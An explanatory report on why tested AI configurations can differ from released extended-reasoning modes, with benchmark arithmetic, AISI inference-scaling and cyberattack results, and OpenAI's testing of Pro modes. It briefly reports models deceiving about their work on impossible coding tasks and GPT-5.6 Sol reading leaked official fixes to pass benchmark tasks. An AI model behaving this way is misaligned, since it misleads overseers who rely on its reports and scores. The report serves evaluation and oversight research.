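# Testing extended-reasoning modes before release: the gap between the AI configuration evaluated and the one deployed

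## What are extended-reasoning modes, and how can a released configuration differ from the one tested?

On March 5, 2026, OpenAI released two versions of a new language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking and the stronger GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which reports the release's safety tests, covers only GPT-5.4 Thinking.

An extended-reasoning mode, such as GPT-5.4 Pro, is a product setting that uses much more computation per answer than a model's standard reasoning mode. Several AI developers sell such modes for hard problems in mathematics, programming and science. Developers also test new models for dangerous abilities before release, but they have often tested only the standard mode. Whether those results apply to the extended mode depends on what that mode changes.

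### Weights, tokens and reasoning models

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn text into more text. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed until the developer trains the model further. The model handles text in tokens, which are roughly short words or pieces of longer ones, and produces them one at a time. Each new token requires another pass through the weights, so a longer output takes more computation. Computation used while a model answers, rather than during training, is usually called inference compute or test-time compute.

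A reasoning model generates a long stretch of working before its answer. OpenAI trains its reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that this training teaches the models to "try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes". The working consists of reasoning tokens, which customers pay for but do not see. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the number of these tokens ranges from a few hundred to tens of thousands, depending on the problem.

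### Three ways to spend more computation on an answer

The simplest way to extend reasoning is to let the model think for longer in a single chain of reasoning. Later steps build on earlier ones, so the model can find a mistake and go back. A setting called reasoning effort controls this. OpenAI's scale has seven values, from "none" to "max", though a given model may not support all of them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists "medium" as the default and "max" as the highest setting for GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the company's cheaper models. The setting guides how much the model reasons but doesn't fix the amount, so even at a high setting the model uses fewer tokens on easy tasks.

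In parallel thinking, the system produces several lines of reasoning at once, and a selector picks one or merges them into a single answer. The selector might be the same model instructed to compare the candidates, a second model trained to score them, or a majority vote. GPT-6 Astra Pro, announced in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* in September 2026, probably works this way, but OpenAI has become less specific about its Pro products. In 2025 it described the Pro version of GPT-5 as a setting that uses "parallel test time compute". It tells developers only that the current pro mode "performs more model work" than the standard mode and costs more as a result. The newest model also seems to have a pro mode, since TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a software directory, notes that the reseller OpenRouter lists an Astra Pro variant of the November release.

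In the third approach, several agents divide the work. An agent is a model that acts in a loop, using tools such as a browser or a command line and reading the results. A primary agent splits the task among subagents, which work at the same time and return their output for the primary agent to combine. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) introduced "ultra", a setting it describes as working this way, with four agents by default. GPT-6.2 Astra offers developers a similar arrangement as a beta feature. *Google Brings Gemini 4 Carbon To AI Mode In Search* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that Google previewed an agent "swarm" in its Antigravity product in November. Unlike parallel attempts, which all tackle the whole problem, subagents usually take different pieces of it, so the result also depends on how well the primary agent divides the task.

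Developers can combine these methods. GPT-5.6 supports six levels of effort, each available in standard or pro mode, so the model has twelve settings, not counting different numbers of agents.

### What the safety tests are for

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could help someone do severe harm, for instance with a biological weapon or an attack on computer networks. Testers give the model tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, such as using a known software flaw to break into a system. They compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own framework calls for stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology, for example, if it "could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm".

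Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and uses separate alert thresholds as an early warning. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports that the model solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges in an older test set but none of 13 from end to end in a newer one. Google concluded that the model had met the alert threshold but had not reached the critical level.

When developers release a model, they publish their test findings in a system card (Google calls it a model card), along with the model's known limitations and safeguards. Customers and outside researchers usually have no other detailed account of what the developer tested, so it matters which version of the product the card describes.

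Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out the best performance a model is capable of. A working exploit shows that a model can write exploits, but a failed attempt doesn't show that it can't, because the model may have run out of tokens, lacked a debugger, refused the request, or needed one more attempt. A failure is strong evidence of inability only if the elicitation was thorough. This is a reason to run capability tests with safeguards turned down, as OpenAI did for the cybersecurity scores of GPT-5.6, since a refusal would otherwise count as an inability.

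Google's result of zero out of 13 applies only to Gemini 3 Pro at a particular level of effort, with a particular set of tools and number of tries. Google also ran its frontier safety tests in Deep Think, the model's extended-reasoning mode, and describes the results as "consistent" with the original assessment. A developer that doesn't test the extended mode has to rely on a proxy argument, which claims that results for the standard mode are good enough evidence about the extended one. OpenAI made this argument for the Pro version of GPT-5, calling the standard results "strong proxies".

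### The layers of a configuration

A configuration is everything that determines what a user interacts with, and the model's name identifies only part of it. The tested and released configurations can differ in any of the following layers.

- The checkpoint is a saved version of the weights. Developers save many during training, and the one they tested may not be the one they release. OpenAI made substantial changes to GPT-6.2 in the last three or four days before launch, according to a company employee whom Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, cites, and he believed that some early reviewers had missed them. Those reviewers were judging a product, not its safety, and the account leaves open whether the weights changed or something around them. One name can also cover two versions at the same time: OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's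 chat window is "slightly different" from GPT-5.6 Sol elsewhere.

- Reasoning effort differs whenever testers choose one level and users another. The scores OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra are "the maximum at any effort", while several of its models default to medium. Published benchmarks can therefore describe a stronger system than most people use. A safety test at the default level would have the opposite fault and describe a weaker system than some people use.

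- The token budget caps how much the model can write, reasoning included. A model that reaches the cap returns an unfinished answer, sometimes with no visible text at all, and OpenAI advises developers who are starting out to reserve at least 25,000 tokens. With a tighter cap, a tester may record as failures what were really interruptions. Time limits have the same effect. On ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to turn real vulnerabilities into working exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 24.9% of tasks with a two-hour limit and 33.7% with six hours.

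- The number of parallel attempts matters most on tasks a model solves only some of the time. Evaluators measure this with pass@k, the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does without its source code, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The unsolved share fell from 12% to less than 1%. The number of agents belongs here too. OpenAI published some GPT-5.6 results for 16 agents beside the default four.

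- The selector decides how much of that gain a user receives. A pass@4 score of 99.2% presumes that someone can tell which of the four attempts is right. An attacker with an exploit can simply run it and see. On an open question the selector has to judge, and a poor one throws good answers away. Outside testers cannot copy a developer's selector exactly. Under *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post about GPT-5.4 Pro on the forum LessWrong, one commenter proposed an approximation: query the standard model many times and have a model choose the best response. The commenter added that OpenAI's interface for developers withholds the reasoning traces, so the substitute selector would have to work from summaries.

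- Tools can change a score as much as extra thinking does. With a Python interpreter GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the benchmark BenchCAD rose from 70.6% to 83.4%. Testers who leave out a tool that customers have will understate what customers can do.

- The system prompt is text that the developer places ahead of the user's message. OpenAI ran its GPT-6 Astra evaluations in a research environment or through its developer interface, and OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may give slightly different output because its prompts and tools differ. Prompts can also change after release. In 2025 OpenAI altered the system prompt of GPT-4o, a model already in service, to make it less sycophantic.

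- Classifiers are separate models that check requests and answers for misuse and can block them. On GPT-5.6 they run while the answer is appearing and sometimes pause it for several seconds. Tests often exclude them on purpose. When OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, the figure described the model alone, without the other safeguards that surround it in the product.

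Testers can also be mistaken about which configuration they are running. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to several hosting companies, warns in its documentation that Amazon's Bedrock service accepts a request for pro mode and "silently ignores it". Anyone who tested "Pro" that way would have tested the standard mode without seeing an error message.

### Capability gaps and behaviour gaps

Differences in these layers cause two separate problems. The first is a capability gap, in which the released system can do things that the tested one could not, usually because it has more effort, a larger budget, extra attempts or better tools. The developer may then leave out safeguards that its own framework would have required, because the tested system fell below a threshold that the released system exceeds.

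In a behaviour gap, the released system acts differently from the tested one, whether or not it is more capable. It might refuse harmful requests less often, misreport its work more often, or go beyond what the user authorised. The released system can also be safer. On OpenAI's internal safety benchmark for computer use, where lower is better, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0% on its own and 4.3% with AutoReview, one of the protections that OpenAI normally deploys in its products. In other cases, the released system can be less safe. For example, if a model refuses a harmful request in seven parallel attempts and complies in the eighth, a selector that favours complete and helpful answers could pick the eighth.

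A gap in capability is easier to predict than a gap in behaviour. Developers build extended modes to do better than the standard mode on hard tasks, so testers know the likely direction of the error and can leave a margin for it. They have no similar guide to how behaviour will differ. In September 2026, OpenAI added a caution to the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026): "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

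The two gaps also require opposite test conditions. Evaluators measuring what a system can do want refusals and classifiers removed and the system given every advantage, while evaluators studying how it will behave want the product as customers will use it, including its safeguards. A single run cannot test both, and a developer could close one gap for an extended mode and leave the other open.

### A setting on the same weights, or further training

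The possible size of either gap depends on whether the extended mode has its own weights. Some modes are only a setting. OpenAI tells developers who want pro mode with GPT-5.6 to keep their selected model and change one parameter, and warns them not to switch to a separate Pro model. Any gains from such a mode come from heavier use of weights that evaluators have already tested in standard mode. This is the best support for the proxy argument, and it also means that an outsider with enough money could roughly imitate the mode.

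For other modes, the developer trains the model further to make good use of long or parallel reasoning, as Google reported doing for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in 2025. If only the extended mode runs on the resulting weights, tests of the standard mode were tests of a different model. The extended mode may differ in both its abilities and what it refuses to do, even with equal computation.

Published descriptions do not always make clear which kind a mode is. Google DeepMind calls Deep Think in Gemini 3 Pro "an optional setting" that improves problem-solving at inference time, which is consistent with unchanged weights but does not confirm them. A selector may have been trained separately while the main model stayed the same. GPT-6 Astra falls in between, because OpenAI trained it to divide work and delegate it to subagents. That skill is in the weights every Astra customer uses, but the model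 can use it only when a product supplies the subagents. A single-agent test of Astra would not test this skill, even though it would use the same weights as the deployed product.

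## How much can more computing at answer time raise what a model can do?

An extended mode can use the same weights that evaluators tested and still do far better than the standard mode, just by making more attempts at each problem. Part of the improvement comes from probability, since more attempts make at least one correct answer more likely. The rest depends on how often the system can identify which of its answers are correct.

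### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a task on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent, so one failure doesn't make the next more likely. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.2 and k = 10, this comes to 1 − 0.8^10, or about 0.89, so a model that fails on most single attempts will usually produce at least one right answer in ten. The proportional gain is largest for tasks the model rarely solves. A model that solves a task once in fifty attempts on average would most likely fail every run of a five-run test, but it would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts.

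But the user receives only one answer. If the selector finds the right answer 60% of the time when at least one attempt contains it, the system is right with probability 0.89 × 0.6, or about 0.54. That is well above the 0.2 for a single attempt but well below 0.89. Choosing at random among the ten attempts would give only 0.2, because a random pick is no better than a single attempt.

Repeated attempts can raise a model's score much more on one test than on another, even if its average single-attempt score is 0.2 on both. If every task on the first test has p = 0.2, pass@10 is 0.89. If half the tasks on the second have p = 0.4 and the rest have p = 0, the model almost always solves the first group within ten attempts but never solves the others, so pass@10 is only about 0.50. An evaluator who knows only that the standard mode scored 20% can't tell which case applies, and so can't predict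 how much ten attempts would add. Predicting this requires a success rate for each task, which means running each task several times.

Real benchmarks look more like the second test. For example, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of SRE-Bench tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. If every task had p = 0.88, four attempts would leave about 0.02% of them unsolved. The actual share was 0.8%, about forty times as high, so a few of the tasks must be much harder for the model than the rest.

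### Shared errors and majority votes

Differences in difficulty also make attempts correlated across a test. If one attempt at a task fails, the task is probably hard, and the next attempt will probably fail too. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the effect. Among N attempts with an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the share that are correct is p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where p is the average chance that an attempt is correct. This shrinks towards zero as N grows if attempts are uncorrelated, but with any positive correlation it never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. In the half-impossible test above, ρ is 0.25, so ten attempts reduce the variance only as much as about three independent ones would, and no number of attempts reduces it more than four independent ones would.

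This matters most for majority voting, which counts answers without judging them and so takes the least computing of any selector. Voting works when the right answer is the most common one. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, gives one tempting wrong answer 45% of the time, and gives various other answers the rest of the time. Ten attempts will include the right answer 97% of the time. But the right answer will win a vote over a hundred attempts only about 4% of the time, compared with 30% for a single attempt, because adding votes makes the most common answer more likely to win.

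Sampling many answers and choosing the most common one can raise a model's average score while lowering its accuracy on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers from each of two small models to all 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level multiple-choice science test. Compared with a single answer, voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. The averages still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, because a few questions gained as much as 70 percentage points. Agreement among the answers didn't show which votes to trust. Even where the first model's answers agreed most, the most common answer was right only about half the time.

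Neither of those models was trained to reason at length. To test the effect of reasoning, Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two open Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, which kept the weights the same. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. That makes voting worse at catching errors, but reasoning also made errors rarer, and the two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH-500, voting over eight attempts instead of relying on one removed about a quarter of the remaining errors for reasoning and non-reasoning models alike. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers that the model seemed confident about, but none of the 280 combinations of method,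 model and benchmark reliably beat a plain count.

Voting can fail with large commercial models too. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that a vote over three runs of a Gemini model scored 77.4 on questions about video, against 78.5 for a single call, because the model tended to misread a scene the same way each time. Voting among different models doesn't always help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

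A better selector could close much of that last gap. When users can test an answer by running it, as with an exploit, pass@k is close to what they get. For advice, diagnosis or an untested laboratory protocol, pass@k is only an upper limit, and evaluators have to measure the selector to know how far below that limit a system falls.

### Larger budgets on seven benchmarks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has done much of the work of measuring these effects. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, gave models far more tokens than published tests usually allow and tracked how scores rose.

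The main experiment used three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). All six ran at high reasoning effort on the same five benchmarks, with the same simple agent software. A model could submit up to 999 answers to a task within its token limit. When a model's working text grew too long for it to read at once, the software replaced the older part with a summary. A second model stopped any run that kept producing the same answer.

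The team ran each task five times under each of two feedback conditions. In one, the software reported whether each submission was correct, and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. In the other, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. The team also reused AISI's existing results on two cybersecurity benchmarks, which came from a similar procedure with correctness feedback. Those results covered ten models on one benchmark and five on the other, bringing the total to twelve models.

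The table shows the usual token budget in published tests, the cap in this study, and the average gain in percentage points from the first to the second.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget | Cap | Gain beyond the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1M | 10M | +11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5M | +11.9 ± 10.4 |
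| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | up to 7.3M | 10M | +1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | up to 16M | 30M | +0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10M | +0.3 ± 0.4, on its own point scale |
| Cyber CTFs (short hacking tasks) | 71 | not compared | 50M | still rising for all ten models |
| The Last Ones (a simulated network attack) | 1, with 32 steps | not compared | 100M | still rising for three of five models |

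The paper doesn't define the ± figures. They are probably the spread across the six models, in which case some models gained almost nothing on FrontierMath while others gained 20 points or more. The FrontierMath row is the least reliable in the table because it covers only twelve tasks, so each task accounts for over eight points.

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small because they are counted from the "usual budget". Testers already give models up to 16 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro, so most of the benefit of extra computation comes before that budget runs out. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post from July 2026, counts from one million tokens instead and reports a rise of about 25% on software tasks by ten million. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models levelled off within the usual budget of only 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra computation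 helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and a model giving medical advice cannot check its answers that way.

On the cyber benchmarks, a curve counted as "still rising" if, at the token cap, it was gaining at least one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, all ten models were still improving on the short hacking tasks at 50 million tokens per attempt. On The Last Ones, two models' curves had flattened. The older model was probably too weak to get further, while the newer, Claude Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the steps.

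On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit again raised scores by 25.2 points when they were told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they weren't. Someone asking an expert question usually can't tell the model whether its answer is right, so the larger gain is weak evidence about ordinary use. It is more relevant to hacking, where an attacker can see whether an attempt worked.

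Newer models generally did better at the largest budgets, mainly because they could solve more of the tasks and did so more consistently, though they didn't always need fewer tokens. On the short hacking tasks, the ten models rank in almost the same order by release date as by score at the cap. A test with a tight budget may therefore miss more of a newer model's ability than of an older one's. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores as a curve over computation.

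### One long attempt or ten short ones

Those gains came from letting a single run go on for longer. McFadyen and colleagues used the same data to estimate what would happen if the same number of tokens were split evenly across ten independent runs, counting a task as solved if any run solved it. The last column below is the score for one long run divided by the score for ten short ones. To match the long run, a selector would have to pick a successful short run in that fraction of the tasks where there is one.

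| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Selector accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 0.501 | 0.784 | 64% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.417 | 0.606 | 69% |
| TerminalBench | 0.657 | 0.720 | 91% |
| FrontierMath | 0.625 | 0.653 | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.673 | 0.701 | 96% |

Pass@10 assumes a perfect selector. With the 60% selector from the earlier example, ten short runs on Humanity's Last Exam would score about 0.36, less than one long run. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, almost any mistake by the selector would eliminate the advantage of ten short runs over one long run.

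The paper's only evidence about a real selector is in a footnote. In the condition without feedback, the normal scoring gave a run credit if any of its submissions was right. When only the first or the last submission counted, scores fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A small pilot suggested that a language model choosing among the submissions could recover "much of the gap on some benchmarks". The footnote gives no figures and doesn't name the benchmarks, so it supports little more than the claim that selectors can sometimes work.

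A language model also graded Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, and a lenient grader would inflate pass@10, since ten attempts give it ten chances to pass a wrong answer. The authors checked the grading with two stronger models. On Humanity's Last Exam, the original grader had wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers, so the gain there looks sound. The HealthBench gain is less certain, because the grader overrated 17% of the submissions in the check by more than 0.2 on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1, and underrated about as many. The authors argue that such errors cancel out, but one good score out of ten is enough to pass, so overrating affects the result more often than underrating. Part of HealthBench's jump from 0.501 to 0.784 may therefore be noise.

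Splitting the token budget across several runs helped only when each run still had enough tokens to make progress. Ten runs began to outscore a single run at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam, but needed at least 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models gained less from splitting on all five benchmarks. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 even scored lower on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one, and Opus 4.6 also did on TerminalBench.

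Parallel modes may still help the newest models. In the experiment, ten runs can do worse than one only because each gets a tenth of the tokens. A commercial mode can run every attempt at full length and charge for all of them, in which case more attempts can't lower pass@k. The experiment compares two ways of using the same token budget, whereas a developer who sells an extended mode usually uses a larger one.

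The third kind of extended mode, in which agents act and read the results, may benefit more from that feedback than from additional agents. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared four strategies on 15 hard programming tasks with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. With 5,000 tokens per task, longer reasoning alone solved 73.3% of the tasks and the best of several attempts solved 77.8%. A single agent that retried after feedback solved 93.3%. A pair of agents, one proposing solutions and one reviewing them, solved 91.1%, so the second agent made no clear difference to the success rate. Fifteen tasks and one model are weak evidence, but the pattern fits McFadyen and colleagues' finding that feedback helps where it allows a search to continue.

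### Cyberattack tasks at tens of millions of tokens

Hacking tasks have a built-in check on success, and extra computation has kept improving results on them up to larger budgets than on most other tests. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI in March 2026, describes tests that AISI and a partner organisation, Irregular, ran on their own private tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, and about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. An average run at that limit cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

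A determined attacker could easily afford these sums, but a full evaluation costs more because it runs many tasks, each several times. According to AISI, a larger token budget rarely changed results before November 2025, because models lost track of what they were doing or failed to recover from mistakes. Newer models could benefit from 10 to 50 times the typical budget. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a capability threshold.

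AISI notes that its samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to estimate success rates precisely, and that it couldn't fully separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it. McFadyen and colleagues' cyber curves also draw on AISI's earlier results, so they aren't independent confirmation.

Longer scenarios show a similar trend. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network and a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. Performance rose steadily with each multiplication of the token budget, and going from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%.

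The reason seems to be that longer tasks take more tokens. In its July post, AISI looked at 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, and compared the time each would take a skilled person with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to finish it. A one-minute task took an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and by the same trend a week-long task would take billions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

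AISI also converted its results into time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI noted in a separate post that the longest task in its suite takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate deserves some caution and probably extrapolates beyond anything the models attempted. The same post reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the suite's longest tasks, even with 2.5 million tokens. When a model does that well in its standard mode, the test can't measure how much an extended mode would add.

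### Effort settings on newer models

AISI's published figures stop at models from spring 2026. Most of the evidence on newer models comes from varying the effort setting, which outsiders can do themselves. On *Argo-Bench* (2026), a set of data-analysis tasks modelled on company workflows, going from low to extra-high effort raised Claude Opus 5.5's score from 32.6 to 59.5 and GPT-6 Astra's from 33.3 to 51.8. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 19.5 to 51.8, matching Astra, so a comparison at low effort would have badly underestimated what the cheaper model could do. Sonnet 5, the previous version, gained only six points over the same range.

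*SciResearch-Eval* (2026), which tests the scientific judgement of agents that run experiments, found the same split between generations. The Claude 5.5 models improved steeply as they reasoned more, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and some models from other developers did not. Together with AISI's results, this suggests that training improves a model's ability to use extra computation. An evaluator can't safely assume that a new model will gain as little from an extended mode as the last one did.

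Higher scores at higher effort can overstate the gain in ability, because more computation also gives a model more time to find a benchmark's loopholes. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models at different effort levels and examined how they reached their answers. In the standard version of SWE-Bench Pro, the files given to the model can include the project's history, which sometimes contains the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its score at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

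### When more thinking lowers accuracy

More reasoning can also make answers worse. Gema and colleagues reported cases of this in *Inverse scaling in test-time compute* (2025). *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites their paper among several that found accuracy rose as reasoning got longer, peaked, and then declined.

The later evidence for a decline is mixed in quality. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) controlled how long two older open models reasoned about 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. They cut the reasoning off at a set length, or inserted the word "Wait" when a model tried to finish early. The stronger model's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% at 16,000. These results show flattening much more clearly than a decline, since a drop of 0.9 points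 on 60 problems is about half a problem. The small drop is also inconsistent with the paper's other main measure, a count of 79 changes from right to wrong beyond 12,000 tokens and only 24 from wrong to right. That is a net loss of 55 answers, when the model had only about 33 right ones to lose.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, studied how models lose right answers. They cut off each chain of reasoning after every step, made the model answer immediately, and checked whether that answer was right. On image-based questions, the five open models they tested reached a right answer and then abandoned it in 11% of multiple-choice cases and 24% of free-form ones. Stopping at the first right answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10% on average, but no real system could do this without knowing the answer in advance. The figure also has the same weakness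 as pass@k, because a model that keeps changing its answer will sometimes reach the right one by luck.

Among newer commercial models, more computing at answer time can raise or lower scores, depending on the model and the task. *CaveBench* (2026) tests physical reasoning from images. On 200 of its questions, switching from low to high effort raised the score of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% and lowered that of Google's Gemini from 15.5% to 8.0%. Sol's score rose from 40% to 100% on scenes with a driven pendulum and fell from 70% to 50% on scenes that show stress in a transparent material. Each kind of scene had only ten examples, so the drop amounts to two questions.

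Sun and colleagues found that a model can lose tasks it had solved before even when its average score stays flat or rises. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but lost eight, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. However, they ran each of these tasks only once per setting, and when they repeated runs on another benchmark, reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance. Because outcomes vary between runs, any single setting will fail some tasks that another would have solved.

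In a dangerous-capability test, the highest effort setting doesn't always give the highest score, and overthinking offers little protection against misuse. Sun and colleagues started at the lowest effort and moved up only when a check showed the answer was wrong. On every model and benchmark they tested, this did at least as well as always using the highest effort. Anyone who can tell whether an attempt has worked can do the same and keep the best result from all the settings.

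### The missing measurements of commercial parallel modes

None of these experiments used a developer's own parallel mode, such as GPT-5.4 Pro or Deep Think. McFadyen and colleagues ran standard models inside their own software and combined the results afterwards. The voting studies used simple rules that anyone can copy, and the effort studies changed a single public setting. A commercial mode might use a trained selector, or let parallel lines of reasoning share partial results. Sharing would mean the attempts were no longer independent, which could improve or worsen performance.

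To apply the arithmetic to a real product, an outsider would need to know how many attempts it makes, how long each one runs and how often the selector picks correctly. Developers know these figures or could measure them, but they generally don't publish them. An outsider who knows only that the standard mode scores 20% can't tell how a ten-attempt mode would score. It could score 89% if the tasks are equally hard and their answers are easy to check, or below 20% if the mode takes a vote and the most common answer is usually wrong.

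## How has OpenAI tested its Pro and multi-agent modes?

OpenAI has published a few direct comparisons between its parallel mode and the matching standard mode, most of them in the GPT-5.5 system card. For earlier releases, it relied mainly on results from the standard mode. Since GPT-5.5, it has reported more about the effect of reasoning effort but less about Pro.

### o3-pro and GPT-5

When OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025, it didn't publish a separate system card. The company said that o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3, so "full safety details can be found in the o3 system card". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, objected that the document is called a system card because "the model isn't the only thing that matters". He wrote that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results and had other launches coming, it should have said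 so. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked to see o3-pro on the same charts as o3, because OpenAI's safety framework relies on test scores and o3-pro would presumably score differently.

Two months later, OpenAI explained why it had not rerun its safety evaluations on GPT-5's Pro setting, "gpt-5-thinking-pro", which the system card lists as the successor to o3-pro. OpenAI reasoned that Pro was the standard thinking model with parallel computing added, and called the standard model's results "strong proxies". Those evaluations cover most of what the card reports about behaviour, including whether the model refuses disallowed requests, flatters users, invents facts or misreports its own work. For example, on coding tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, the standard model was deceptive 17% of the time, compared with 47% for o3. The card gives no such figure for Pro,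 so readers have to assume it would be similar.

OpenAI made an exception for biology and ran those tests on Pro too. It explained that parallel computing "can further increase performance on some evaluations" and that the standard model was already close to the High threshold. This was more careful than its approach to o3-pro, because OpenAI recognised that a small gain matters more when the standard result is near a threshold.

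The card presents the biology scores in charts. According to the accompanying text, all models beat the median expert score of 22.1% on a virology test but fell short of the median expert score of 42% on a test of fixing laboratory protocols. Pro, like the standard model, therefore seems to have beaten the median expert on the first test but not the second. The results had little effect on safeguards because OpenAI had decided to treat GPT-5 as High with or without parallel computing.

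OpenAI ran the capability tests at the model's maximum verbosity, which allowed longer answers than the highest setting then available to developers. It still described the results as "a lower bound for potential capabilities", because longer runs, better prompts or different supporting software might bring out more. OpenAI repeated that caveat in the cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Readers can infer from it that a Pro mode might score higher, but not by how much.

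### GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 without a system card. Parv Mahajan and a co-author discovered this after they ran LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking by mistake, at a cost of $6,000. The scores were higher than they expected. On Fig-QA, which asks about scientific figures, GPT-5.2 Pro without tools did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 with tools, at around 78.3%. They looked for an official result to compare with theirs but couldn't find one.

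They described the problem in a March 2026 LessWrong post, shortly after the release of GPT-5.4 Pro, which also had no card of its own. They believed GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the best system in the world for several tasks relevant to catastrophic misuse, including biological research, but they found no public safety tests of it. They thought a catastrophe was highly unlikely, largely because OpenAI's classifiers would still block dangerous requests. But they were concerned that the release set a bad precedent and left researchers with a false picture of what the strongest systems could do. They estimated that GPT-5.2 Pro had been the best system available for about two months, until Opus 4.6 appeared, for some biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses.

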